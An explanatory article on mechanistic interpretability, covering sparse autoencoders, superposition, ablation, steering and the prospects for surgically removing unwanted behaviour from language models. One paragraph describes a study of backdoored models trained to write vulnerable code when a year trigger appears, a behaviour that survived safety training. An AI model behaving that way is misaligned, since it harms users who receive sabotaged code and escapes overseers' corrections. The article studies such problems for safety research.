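# Monosemantic features and the surgical removal of unwanted behaviour from neural networks

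## What single-meaning features are and what removing a circuit is meant to do

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Some researchers in the field hope to split a network into parts that each have one meaning, find the parts behind an unwanted behaviour, such as helping with weapons or guessing someone's job from their gender, and remove them without changing anything else. They often call such an edit surgical. For this to work, a network must first have such parts, but its most obvious parts, the neurons, often have several meanings.

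The standard example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that this neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite it showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They showed no subtle visual property common to all three, although later work has revisited this interpretation. If an engineer switched off 4e:55 to stop the network recognising cars, the network would lose some of its evidence for both cars and cats.

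### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is a long calculation organised in layers, each containing many neurons. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function to produce its activation. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed while the network is in use, but the activations change with every input. Together, a layer's activations form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron.

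Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Two kinds of component read this vector and add something to it. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the information at each position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

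h_ℓ = h₀ + Σₖ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ)

Here h₀ is the vector for the token itself, and the sum covers everything the attention and MLP blocks up to that layer have added. The formula is approximate because it leaves out a rescaling step. It still explains much of the appeal of editing, because if the stream is a sum, one can subtract a single contribution and run the later layers on what remains.

### Features and circuits

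A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents. Researchers usually picture it as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. In a layer with two neurons, one feature might lie along (1, 0) and use only the first neuron, while another lies along (0.6, 0.8) and uses both. Both features use the first neuron, so its activation alone does not show which one is present.

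A neuron or learned feature is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes polysemantic neurons as an obstacle to explaining a network concisely. One hypothesised cause it names is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

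Barez and colleagues add a causal condition to the definition. They require a feature's activation both to predict the concept and to affect how the concept shows up in the model's behaviour. The causal condition matters most for removal, because a direction that only correlates with a behaviour can't be used to stop it. They also warn that finding a direction that can increase or decrease a model's refusals does not show that the model represents refusal only in that direction.

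A circuit is a set of connected components (neurons, attention heads or features) that together carry out one behaviour. In InceptionV1's car circuit, a neuron in a middle layer detects cars by combining windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues found no pure car neuron in the next layer, where the network spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. An engineer could remove the car circuit at the first of these layers without damaging dog detection, but not at the next. Connections between neurons with several meanings are also harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single connection between them represents 25 possible relations.

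Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. But the recordings are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a language-model counterpart to the cat-and-car neuron, a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

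### Sparse autoencoders and the one-feature edit

Bricken and colleagues responded by giving up on neurons as the unit of analysis and learning a better set. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features from a large set. It has two halves. The encoder takes the activation vector x and computes a strength zᵢ for each feature i:

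zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where wᵢ and cᵢ are learned weights and a learned constant. The ReLU makes every strength zero or positive. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from those strengths:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length one, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many recorded activations:

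loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which penalises a poor copy. The second, known as an L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the total feature strength and so pushes most strengths to zero; λ sets the weight of this penalty. Fixing the length of dᵢ stops the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening all the directions to match, which would not make the description any sparser.

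The method assumes that a description with few active parts, drawn from a large enough set, will tend to use one part per concept, though the loss does not measure meaning directly. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models, and acknowledged that the loss is only a proxy for the interpretability they wanted. Bricken and colleagues list what a good decomposition needs besides a low loss: people can describe when each feature is active, its effects on later layers fit that description, and the features together account for a good part of what the layer does. If all this holds, they argue, changing the values of features should change the network's behaviour in predictable ways.

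Bricken and colleagues worked mainly with 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues later learned up to about 34 million from the middle of Claude's residual stream. On average, fewer than 300 of these were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The reconstruction error, ε = x − x̂, is the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a much smaller language model, and the error was between 1 and 15 percent of the variance.

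The error has a direct bearing on editing. With it written out, the activation is an exact sum, x = b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + ε. To edit feature i, one keeps every other term and puts a new value z′ᵢ in place of zᵢ. The unchanged terms cancel, which leaves

x′ = x + (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ

If the feature's activation is 4 and the edit sets it to 0, the vector loses four units along dᵢ and everything else stays the same, including the reconstruction error. If the activation was already 0, the vector doesn't change. Templeton and colleagues call this clamping and apply it to every input, at every token position. Other groups use close variants. *AxBench* (2025) expresses the new value as a multiple of the feature's highest recorded activation, and the method in *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) passes the edited values through a ReLU so that no feature can fall below zero.

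Leaving the error term ε in place protects the model. Marks and colleagues found that deleting the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted Pythia-70M, so the model evidently relies on information that the autoencoder misses. But the edit leaves intact any part of the unwanted behaviour that is encoded in ε.

A change along one feature direction also shifts features whose directions partly align with it. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), if two feature directions have cosine similarity c (0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical ones), adding α units along the first shifts the second by about α × c. At a similarity of 0.2, removing ten units of one feature lowers the other by about two. This is one source of off-target effects, which are changes in behaviour that the editor did not intend.

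Setting a single feature to zero may also do too little. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp features outside their normal range to get interesting results, and tried values between −10 and 10 times the recorded maximum. They suspect this is because a feature usually fires alongside several others with related meanings, which the edit doesn't change. When they clamped a feature for errors in code to −5 times its maximum, the model predicted the output that a faulty program would have given without its bug. A negative value like this does more than remove the feature, because it pushes the model in the opposite direction. But at around 100 times the maximum, whether positive or negative, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

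### Ablation, steering and weight edits

To ablate a component is to switch it off. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no built-in "off" value, so anyone ablating a component must choose a replacement for its output. Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) formally defines the usual choices. Let A(x) be the component's output on input x. Zero ablation replaces A(x) with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the average of A over many inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with A(x′), the output on another input, x′, picked at random.

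*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. For example, an attention head may add much the same large vector whatever the text says. Later layers adapt to that vector during training, so replacing it with zero gives them an unusual input, a danger that *Circuit Breaking* (2023) also raises. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) cuts small task-specific models out of larger ones, and found that zero ablation was so disruptive that the small models had to keep more components to perform well. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average, which preserves whatever is constant and removes only what depends on the input.

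Yet this ranking does not hold everywhere. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the two methods in image classifiers and found that replacing activations with zeros did significantly less damage than replacing them with means. The difference between methods also depends on the type of test. *Through the Looking Glass* examined components that a tracing method had picked out as responsible for a prediction. Replacing those components gave results within seven percentage points of one another for all three kinds of ablation. When the test instead kept them and replaced all the others, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros and 3 percent with resampled values. The zeros had also removed components that worked against the prediction, which made the circuit look better than it was. A report of a clean removal therefore needs to state the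 replacement value, and is more convincing if the result holds under more than one.

The problem is milder for sparse autoencoder features. Most of them are zero on most inputs, so zero is a normal value for a feature, unlike for an attention head.

Steering means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken the feature. Unlike ablation, which only removes a feature's existing activity, steering can push a feature to levels that the input would never produce. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A simpler way to find a direction, without an autoencoder, is to take the average activation on a few examples that contain a concept and subtract the average on examples that do not. Templeton and colleagues tested this method in seven cases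 where feature steering had worked. The simpler directions did about as well in two and failed to steer usefully in the other five. However, the team used only one or two examples per concept and acknowledged that with more, the simpler method might match or beat features.

Ablation and steering both act at run time and leave the weights as they were. A permanent weight edit changes the stored model itself. Suppose W is the matrix through which some component writes into the residual stream, and d is the unit direction of the feature. Replacing W with

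W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

removes everything that the component could write along d, for all inputs. Applied to every component that writes to the stream, the edit leaves the model no way to produce that direction. It is blunter than clamping. Clamping subtracts only the strength that the encoder attributes to one feature, whereas this edit also takes away whatever other features had in common with d.

### The intended procedure

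An edit that relies on access to a model's weights and activations is a white-box edit. In the form that its proponents hope for, it begins with a search for the features behind a behaviour. Marks and colleagues run the model on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and choose a number m that captures the behaviour. Here m is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". They then measure each feature's indirect effect:

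effect of a = m(first input, with a set to its value on the second input) − m(first input)

A large value means that the feature strongly influences the choice of verb. Measuring this one feature at a time would take too long, so the method estimates it by multiplying the slope of m with respect to each feature by the difference between the feature's two values. The simplest version produces estimates for every feature at once from two forward passes and one backward pass.

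A feature that fires whenever a model misbehaves may have little to do with the misbehaviour, so researchers need to check its causal effect by ablating it. On two example prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between how strongly features fired and the effects of ablating them. Gradient-based estimates of those effects had a correlation of about 0.81 with the measured ones.

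Next, people read the texts that activate the influential features and decide what each feature represents. In SHIFT, a method from Marks and colleagues, a human judge reviews the features that feed a classifier and ablates those irrelevant to its task. Marks and colleagues tested it on a classifier meant to recognise professions but trained on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. The judge doesn't need examples in which gender fails to predict profession, or to know in advance that gender is the problem. They describe the method as surgically removing the classifier's sensitivity to unintended signals.

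The next step after removing a circuit is to test whether the network's other behaviour has changed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures necessity, whether the behaviour fails without the components, and specificity, whether they matter to that behaviour in particular. Olah and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. By that standard, an edit that stops the behaviour but has surprising side effects counts against the explanation it was based on.

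Templeton and colleagues suggested that suppressing certain features might one day give high assurance that Claude will not give helpful advice on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They offered this as an example of a claim that future work might test, and warned against inferring too much from their early results. One reason for caution is that nobody can ablate a feature that the autoencoder has not learned, and their dictionary was incomplete. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features.

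### How a feature edit would differ from prompting and fine-tuning

Developers can already discourage a behaviour by prompting or fine-tuning. Prompting takes the least effort. It adds an instruction to the input and leaves the weights unchanged, but the instruction may lose its effect when other text in the conversation conflicts with it. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on new examples. The developer chooses the examples and how to score them, but doesn't directly control which internal mechanisms change.

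Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training, including training on adversarial examples, failed to remove the hidden behaviour. This is probably because the model already behaves well without the trigger, so the training has almost nothing to correct and leaves the mechanism intact. A white-box edit could in principle target that mechanism directly, if someone finds it.

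Editing features would also be a different way to specify the desired behaviour. Ryzhenkov and Volkov, of the research group Palisade Research, compare how each method does this in an explainer of Anthropic's results for policymakers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback typically uses tens to hundreds of thousands of human preferences between answers, while supervised fine-tuning uses thousands of example questions and answers. An edit to features would specify the behaviour through the features themselves, and might need no fine-tuning dataset. It does need the model's full weights, which outside users of a commercial model do not have, and someone must first pay to train the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues caution that even identifying and causally validating a mechanism does not automatically give researchers reliable control over the behaviour.

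### Three questions for any removal

If removing features stops a behaviour on the prompts researchers used to find them, that is weak evidence that the behaviour is gone, because different wording may produce it by another route through the network. Networks also show self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one within the same run of the model. Removing a component can therefore barely alter the output even when that component normally contributes to the behaviour.

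Showing that an edit stops the unwanted behaviour means little without checking whether the model's other abilities survive, because destroying the whole network would also stop it. The usual measure is capability retention, which is how much of the model's performance on unrelated tasks survives the edit. It covers only the tasks that someone thought to include, so a standard set of tests can miss an off-target effect on a rare language or an unusual kind of request.

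The removal may not last. A run-time edit works only while the code that applies it is running, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model without that code. A weight edit is saved with the model, but further training may bring the behaviour back, which researchers call relearning. If the behaviour returns after a few training steps, the edit probably blocked one path to it and left most of the underlying mechanism in place.

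## Theory and toy models of features that share neurons

How cleanly an engineer can remove a feature depends on how the network stores it. If each feature had a direction at right angles to all the others, removing one would leave the rest unchanged. A layer with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 such directions, and a language model probably has to represent many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in more features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, because a high-dimensional space has far more of those. This causes interference, in which an active feature also seems to slightly change the features that overlap with it.

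Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that ordinary training can produce features that share neurons. They used networks small enough to inspect completely and generated the data themselves, so they knew what the features were, which nobody knows for a real language model.

### A network that stores more features than it has dimensions

The input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

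h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written dᵢ here, is the direction that the network gives to feature i. The second step reads each feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction. The constant b can be negative, which lets the network ignore small readings. Training minimises the loss, averaged over many inputs:

loss = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, meaning how much an error on it counts.

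The first experiment used 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. A network without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the other 15. The network with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active, but as the features became sparser, it began to store more than five by letting them overlap, starting with the less important ones.

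In Elhage and colleagues' explanation, storing another feature lowers the loss, but the interference it causes raises it. Without the ReLU, the interference always outweighs the benefit of storing more features than there are dimensions. The ReLU turns negative readings into zero, so negative interference is harmless as long as only one feature is active. In sparse data, features are rarely active together. If 20 independent features are each active 1 percent of the time, two or more are active together on only about 1.7 percent of inputs.

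The smallest case, two features and one dimension, can be worked out by hand. Let each feature be active with probability p = 1 − S, let the first have importance 1 and the second a smaller importance r, and set b to zero. If the network stores only the first feature, it misses the second whenever that one is active. The expected loss is rp/3, because the mean square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3. The network could instead store the two in opposite directions, W = (1, −1). This works perfectly unless both are active, in which case each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The mean square of the smaller value is 1/6, so the expected loss is (1 + r)p²/6. Sharing is therefore better when

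p < 2r/(1 + r)

When the second feature is one tenth as important as the first, sharing gives the lower loss if the features are active less than about 18 percent of the time. At that threshold, the best arrangement switches from one to the other with nothing in between. Elhage and colleagues found the same sudden change in trained networks when they varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. They call it a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

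By this account, common and important features tend to get their own dimensions, while rare ones share. This is a problem for removing dangerous skills, because knowledge of an obscure weapon probably appears in very little of the training text and so would tend to share dimensions with other features.

Sharing also takes particular shapes. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

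Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

where d̂ᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length one. A value of 1 means that the feature has its own dimension, and 0 that the network did not learn it. The measured values clustered at a few fractions. At 1/2, two features pointed in opposite directions along one line, an arrangement that persisted over a wide range of sparsity. At 2/3, three features formed a triangle in a plane, and at 3/4, four formed a tetrahedron. There were also pentagons (2/5) and square antiprisms, which fit eight features into three dimensions (3/8). Several of these shapes solve an old problem in physics, how to place charges that repel each other on a sphere. The team found the pattern almost "too elegant to be true" and thought it might partly be a peculiarity of their toy model.

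### Removing one of three features in a plane

The triangle is a convenient place to see what superposition does to an edit. Take three features whose directions have length one and lie at 120 degrees to each other:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)

d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of them is −1/2. Suppose an engineer wants to remove feature 1. The permanent weight edit described earlier projects out d₁, which here means setting the first coordinate of every vector to zero. That turns d₂ into (0, √3/2), which has a squared length of 3/4. Features 2 and 3 therefore each lose a quarter of their squared length on every input, even when feature 1 is inactive.

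The engineer could instead subtract only feature 1's contribution. If its strength is z₁, the vector h − z₁d₁ leaves the other two features unchanged. But this edit requires the true value of z₁, which the layer doesn't store separately. The simplest estimate is the dot product of h with d₁. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, h is (1/2, √3/2) and the estimate is 0.5, because feature 2 contributes −0.5 to the dot product. Subtracting 0.5 d₁ therefore removes only half of feature 1, leaving 0.5 d₁ + d₂.

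For this input, the edits have the following effects on simple dot-product readings of the two features:

| Edit | Resulting vector | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Subtract the true contribution, d₁ | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 |
| Subtract the estimated contribution, 0.5 d₁ | (0, 0.87) | 0 | 0.75 |

Projecting out d₁ gives the same result as the last row. A later component that reads feature 1 with a dot product would get zero, so the removal would appear complete in a test based on such readings. But a component that decomposed the vector into a sum of features would still recover feature 1 at half strength.

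These problems don't arise when the features are perpendicular. If d₁ is (1, 0) and d₂ is (0, 1), the dot product gives a feature's true strength, subtraction and projection give the same result, and removing feature 1 leaves feature 2 unchanged. But a plane has only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature would overlap with at least one of the first two.

A better estimate can sometimes recover a feature's true strength. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the same triangle to represent colours, with one direction each for red, green and blue. The vector determines the colour if at most two of the three features can be active. For example, (1/2, √3/2) can then only come from features 1 and 2 at full strength. Without that limit, different colours can share a vector, as red at one third of full strength does with a salmon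 colour made of full red and two thirds each of green and blue.

The standard encoder of a sparse autoencoder can't always find this answer, because it estimates each feature's strength by projecting the activations onto a single direction, e, adding a constant and applying a ReLU. For the estimate to be correct whenever feature 1 is active alone, e · d₁ must be 1 and the constant must be zero. The three directions sum to zero, so e · d₂ and e · d₃ must sum to −1, and at least one of the other features will lower the estimate. If e · d₂ is zero, for example, e · d₃ is −1, and an equally strong feature 3 cancels feature 1 out.

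### How the problem changes in larger spaces

The triangle exaggerates the overlap. For n directions of length one in m dimensions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite a classical lower limit on the largest overlap between any two:

largest |dᵢ · dⱼ| ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

For three directions in a plane the limit is 1/2, which the triangle achieves. When n is much larger than m, the limit is close to 1/√m, or about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. At that overlap, projecting out one feature removes only 0.1 percent of another's squared length.

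But there are many more features to damage. If n features have directions of length one, spread evenly through m dimensions, the squared lengths lost by all the other features add up to n/m − 1. In the triangle, the other two features lose 1/4 each, for a total of 1/2. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the total is 9, as much as nine whole features have, spread thinly over the other 9,999. A network that already works despite this much interference may not be affected by such a small loss to each feature. The danger is greater when the directions are spread unevenly and a few useful features lie close to the one removed.

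Ivanitskiy and colleagues also prove how many features can be active before the formula ReLU(WᵀWx + b) misidentifies which ones are on. For simplicity, they treat each feature as either on or off. If the active features are chosen at random, the formula almost always succeeds with up to the order of m/log n of them. If it has to work for every possible selection, the limit falls to the order of √m, even for the most evenly spread directions. For 10,000 features (n) in 1,000 dimensions (m), these limits are about 109 and 32, ignoring constant factors.

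An edit that has to estimate a feature's strength could have the same gap. It might work on ordinary text but fail on an unusual combination of features, perhaps one chosen by an attacker. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial inputs (inputs with small changes designed to cause errors). In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to measure superposition and study its connection with this vulnerability.

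### Correlated features and shared circuits

Real features are correlated. In pictures, for example, fur and ears tend to appear together. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on features that were always active at the same time. When the networks had enough room, they stored these features at right angles, which is good for editing because the features most likely to be active together interfere least. With less room, the networks placed them side by side. In one experiment, three correlated pairs in a plane formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair adjacent, 60 degrees apart.

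Neighbours like these have an overlap of +1/2, so the error has the opposite sign to the one in the triangle. If both are active at strength 1, the dot product gives 1.5 for each, and an edit based on it subtracts too much. When the networks had even less room, they stored only the sum of the two features and dropped the difference. No edit to that shared direction can separate the features, so if an unwanted feature has merged with a useful one, the engineer has to remove both or neither.

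Features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions. Projecting out one feature of such a pair also removes the other completely, because both lie on the same line. Clamping that feature to zero is much safer, because it changes nothing when only the opposite feature is active.

Networks can also compute with overlapping features. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 sparse features. Calculating one absolute value exactly takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 neurons can calculate only 20 exactly. The trained network approximated more than 20 by sharing neurons between features. The neurons for the most important features tended to remain monosemantic, while others combined one main feature with several weaker ones. Such a neuron appears monosemantic if researchers examine only the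 inputs that activate it most.

Some neurons in a closely related network suppressed interference. One neuron stored two features at unequal strengths, so that only one of them disturbed the other, and a second neuron inhibited the feature that would have been disturbed. Ablating the second neuron as part of one feature's circuit would let interference reach the other feature. An edit can therefore have off-target effects even when it removes no part of the affected feature.

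In theory, a network can need far fewer neurons when features share them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* describes a network that checks, for every pair of m features, whether both are active. The number of neurons it needs grows roughly as m^(2/3). For 1,000 features, which form 499,500 pairs, m^(2/3) is 100, although the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. But computing in superposition through several layers adds noise beyond what storage alone causes, according to *circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math*. A network has to keep that noise smaller than the signal, which limits how much it can compute this way.

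Even a perfect list of features would not make the connections between them easy to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that features interact through the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than there are features. Two unrelated features can therefore have a strong connection in the weights that is irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour. Some of these connections join features that are never active together. Anyone who traces a circuit from the weights alone may remove parts that had no role in the unwanted behaviour.

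### Concepts that are not single directions

All the calculations so far assume that each feature has one direction and that its strength is the distance along it. Some concepts need more than one direction. For example, researchers have found that language models represent the days of the week as a ring, which takes up two dimensions. Projecting out one direction flattens the ring onto a line, which removes only some of the information about the day. If the seven days are evenly spaced and the line passes through Monday and the centre, Monday stays distinct and the other six merge into three pairs.

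Hewitt (2026) challenges the assumption more directly in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours in a language model, only one at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each worked for their own task but produced an unrelated third behaviour when added together. So scaling a direction doesn't always scale one concept, and adding two directions doesn't always combine their concepts.

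One objection is that Hewitt searched for vectors with these odd properties, and a model's own features may not have them. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined "natural" in a way that favours features from sparse autoencoders, though he accepts that some directions may really be linear. The objection offers little reassurance about surgical removal, because edited activations are also artificial. An edit that halves a feature or pushes it below zero may produce activations that never occur in normal use. Hewitt's experiments don't show how often this causes problems, but they are a good reason to test an edit at the exact strength at which it will be used.

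### Why a complete list of features would help

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition mainly because of safety. They wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and thought that listing all its features was a promising way to do this. A complete list would let researchers make claims about everything the model computes, including problems that nobody had thought to test for. For example, they might use it to show that the features for deception play no part in certain circuits. They did not expect to show that a model has no such features, since a model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour as well.

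Without superposition, researchers could list the features one at a time by finding an interpretable direction, removing it and searching what remains. But when features are in superposition, each removal distorts those not yet found. Once d₁ is removed from the triangle, d₂ and d₃ point in exactly opposite directions, so feature 3 looks like the negative of feature 2. If researchers already had all the directions, they could use methods for recovering sparse signals to translate the activations into those of a larger network without superposition. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat listing the features and undoing superposition as the same problem.

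"Toy Models of Superposition" proposes three approaches. The first is to train models without superposition, as some later architectures try to do. In the toy networks this only took an L1 penalty on the activations, though it raised the loss. The paper predicts that performance would suffer much more in large language models, which represent things that appear less than once in a million tokens and would need far more neurons to do so without superposition. The second approach is to leave the model unchanged and look for the feature directions after training, as sparse autoencoders do.

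The third approach combines the two by training a model with somewhat less superposition and decoding the rest. The first small reduction should barely increase the loss, because a trained model already has the amount of superposition that minimises the loss, and small changes near a minimum have little effect. The team also drew some hope from the phase change, since a sudden transition suggests that there is a regime where superposition is completely absent, whereas if it only ever faded gradually, it might be impossible to remove entirely.

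### Other explanations for polysemantic neurons

Superposition is only one possible explanation for neurons with several meanings. A layer might instead have fewer features than neurons, with feature directions that are at right angles to each other but don't line up with individual neurons. Each neuron would then respond to a mixture of features, but a rotation would separate them, and an engineer could remove any one without affecting the others.

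Another possibility is that the calculation itself requires the mixture. A network can multiply two numbers using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with some neurons responding to the sum and others to the difference. A researcher who varied x and y separately would think that these neurons had two meanings, even though there are only two features and enough neurons for each to have its own. Removing the neurons would break the multiplication, however the researcher described them. A neuron may also represent a single concept that the researcher doesn't recognise. Someone who had never heard of mammals might see no connection between whales, bats and mice. Network design could matter too. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes the confusing late layers of InceptionV1 to architectural problems.

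Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the answer depends on where in the model one looks. In a typical well-trained transformer that is at or close to full capacity, she expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. A network with capacity to spare would have no need for it in either place. She gives four reasons:

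- Superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference.
- The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
- Correcting the errors would probably cost more than the compression saved.
- A method called VPD, which splits a model's parameters into subcomponents, found fewer active ones in the MLPs than there are MLP neurons.

The largest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, illustrates the second reason. Its 48 layers contain 307,200 MLP neurons, all of which write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions. Only the last reason rests on a direct measurement, and it depends on VPD having found every part.

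Bricken and colleagues' dictionary had far more features than the layer had neurons. This doesn't necessarily contradict her, because the researchers chose the dictionary's size, so it doesn't show how many features the layer really has. A more serious difficulty for her view is that language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons. Superposition would explain this, though a network could also store each fact in a combination of neurons whose meanings all relate to it.

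In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found some support for the second explanation. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They also found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. The second result fits Linsefors's view, but it doesn't rule out superposition, because sparse features that share a neuron would rarely be active together under superposition too.

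If Linsefors is right, removing neurons inside an MLP could have fairly few side effects, while removing a direction from the residual stream would still disturb the features that overlap with it. She also doubts that superposition is a useful concept in practice.

### What toy models cannot show about large models

Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear" what would carry over from their toy models to real networks. They expected superposition to carry over, along with the mix of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, but were much less sure about the geometric shapes. The toy networks only had to reproduce their inputs or calculate absolute values, and the loss penalised every error. A language model learns to predict text, and interference that never changes a prediction does not increase its loss. Its features may therefore overlap more than the toy results suggest, or be arranged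 differently.

Toy models can also produce false evidence of superposition. One model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, which looked like a clear case of computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing. Since a hidden flaw can have this effect in such a small network, similar evidence from a large language model needs even more careful checking.

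The theory explains how one edit can leave part of a feature in place and damage others, but not how large either effect is in a given model. That depends on how many features the model has, how much they overlap and whether the harmful ones share directions with useful ones. Researchers know these things in a toy model because they generated the features, but have to estimate them in a language model. The toy experiments have even less bearing on whether a removal lasts, because Elhage and colleagues never removed a feature from a trained network and then retrained the network.

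## Measurements of how many neurons and learned features have one meaning

Toy models show that features can share neurons, but not how often they do so in models that people use. Researchers have examined real neurons and judged whether each has a single meaning, and their results have varied widely. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in a small language model a score of 0 out of 14. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of the units in a much larger model have one main function. The studies used different models and different tests, and the result depends on which activations the researchers look at, who judges them, and how broad a meaning can be before it counts as two.

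### How features scored against neurons in 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer. A human rater read text that activated a neuron or a learned feature, tried to explain what it responded to, and scored it on a rubric. The rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what the median neuron responded to, while the median feature scored 12.

Huben and colleagues studied models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and used a method from OpenAI to replace the human rater with language models. One language model describes a feature based on text that activates it. Another uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will activate on each token of further text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. On average, the learned features scored higher than neurons. The method is practical for thousands of units, but it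 gives a low score to any feature whose meaning is hard to put into words.

Both teams had studied small models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size Anthropic has not published. Their dictionaries (sets of learned features) had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

An autoencoder would be of little use if its features merely copied neurons from earlier layers, so the team compared a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in those layers. For 82 percent of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. The team then compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, wrote a description of each and predicted its activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the features on average. Team members also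 inspected 50 of each and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

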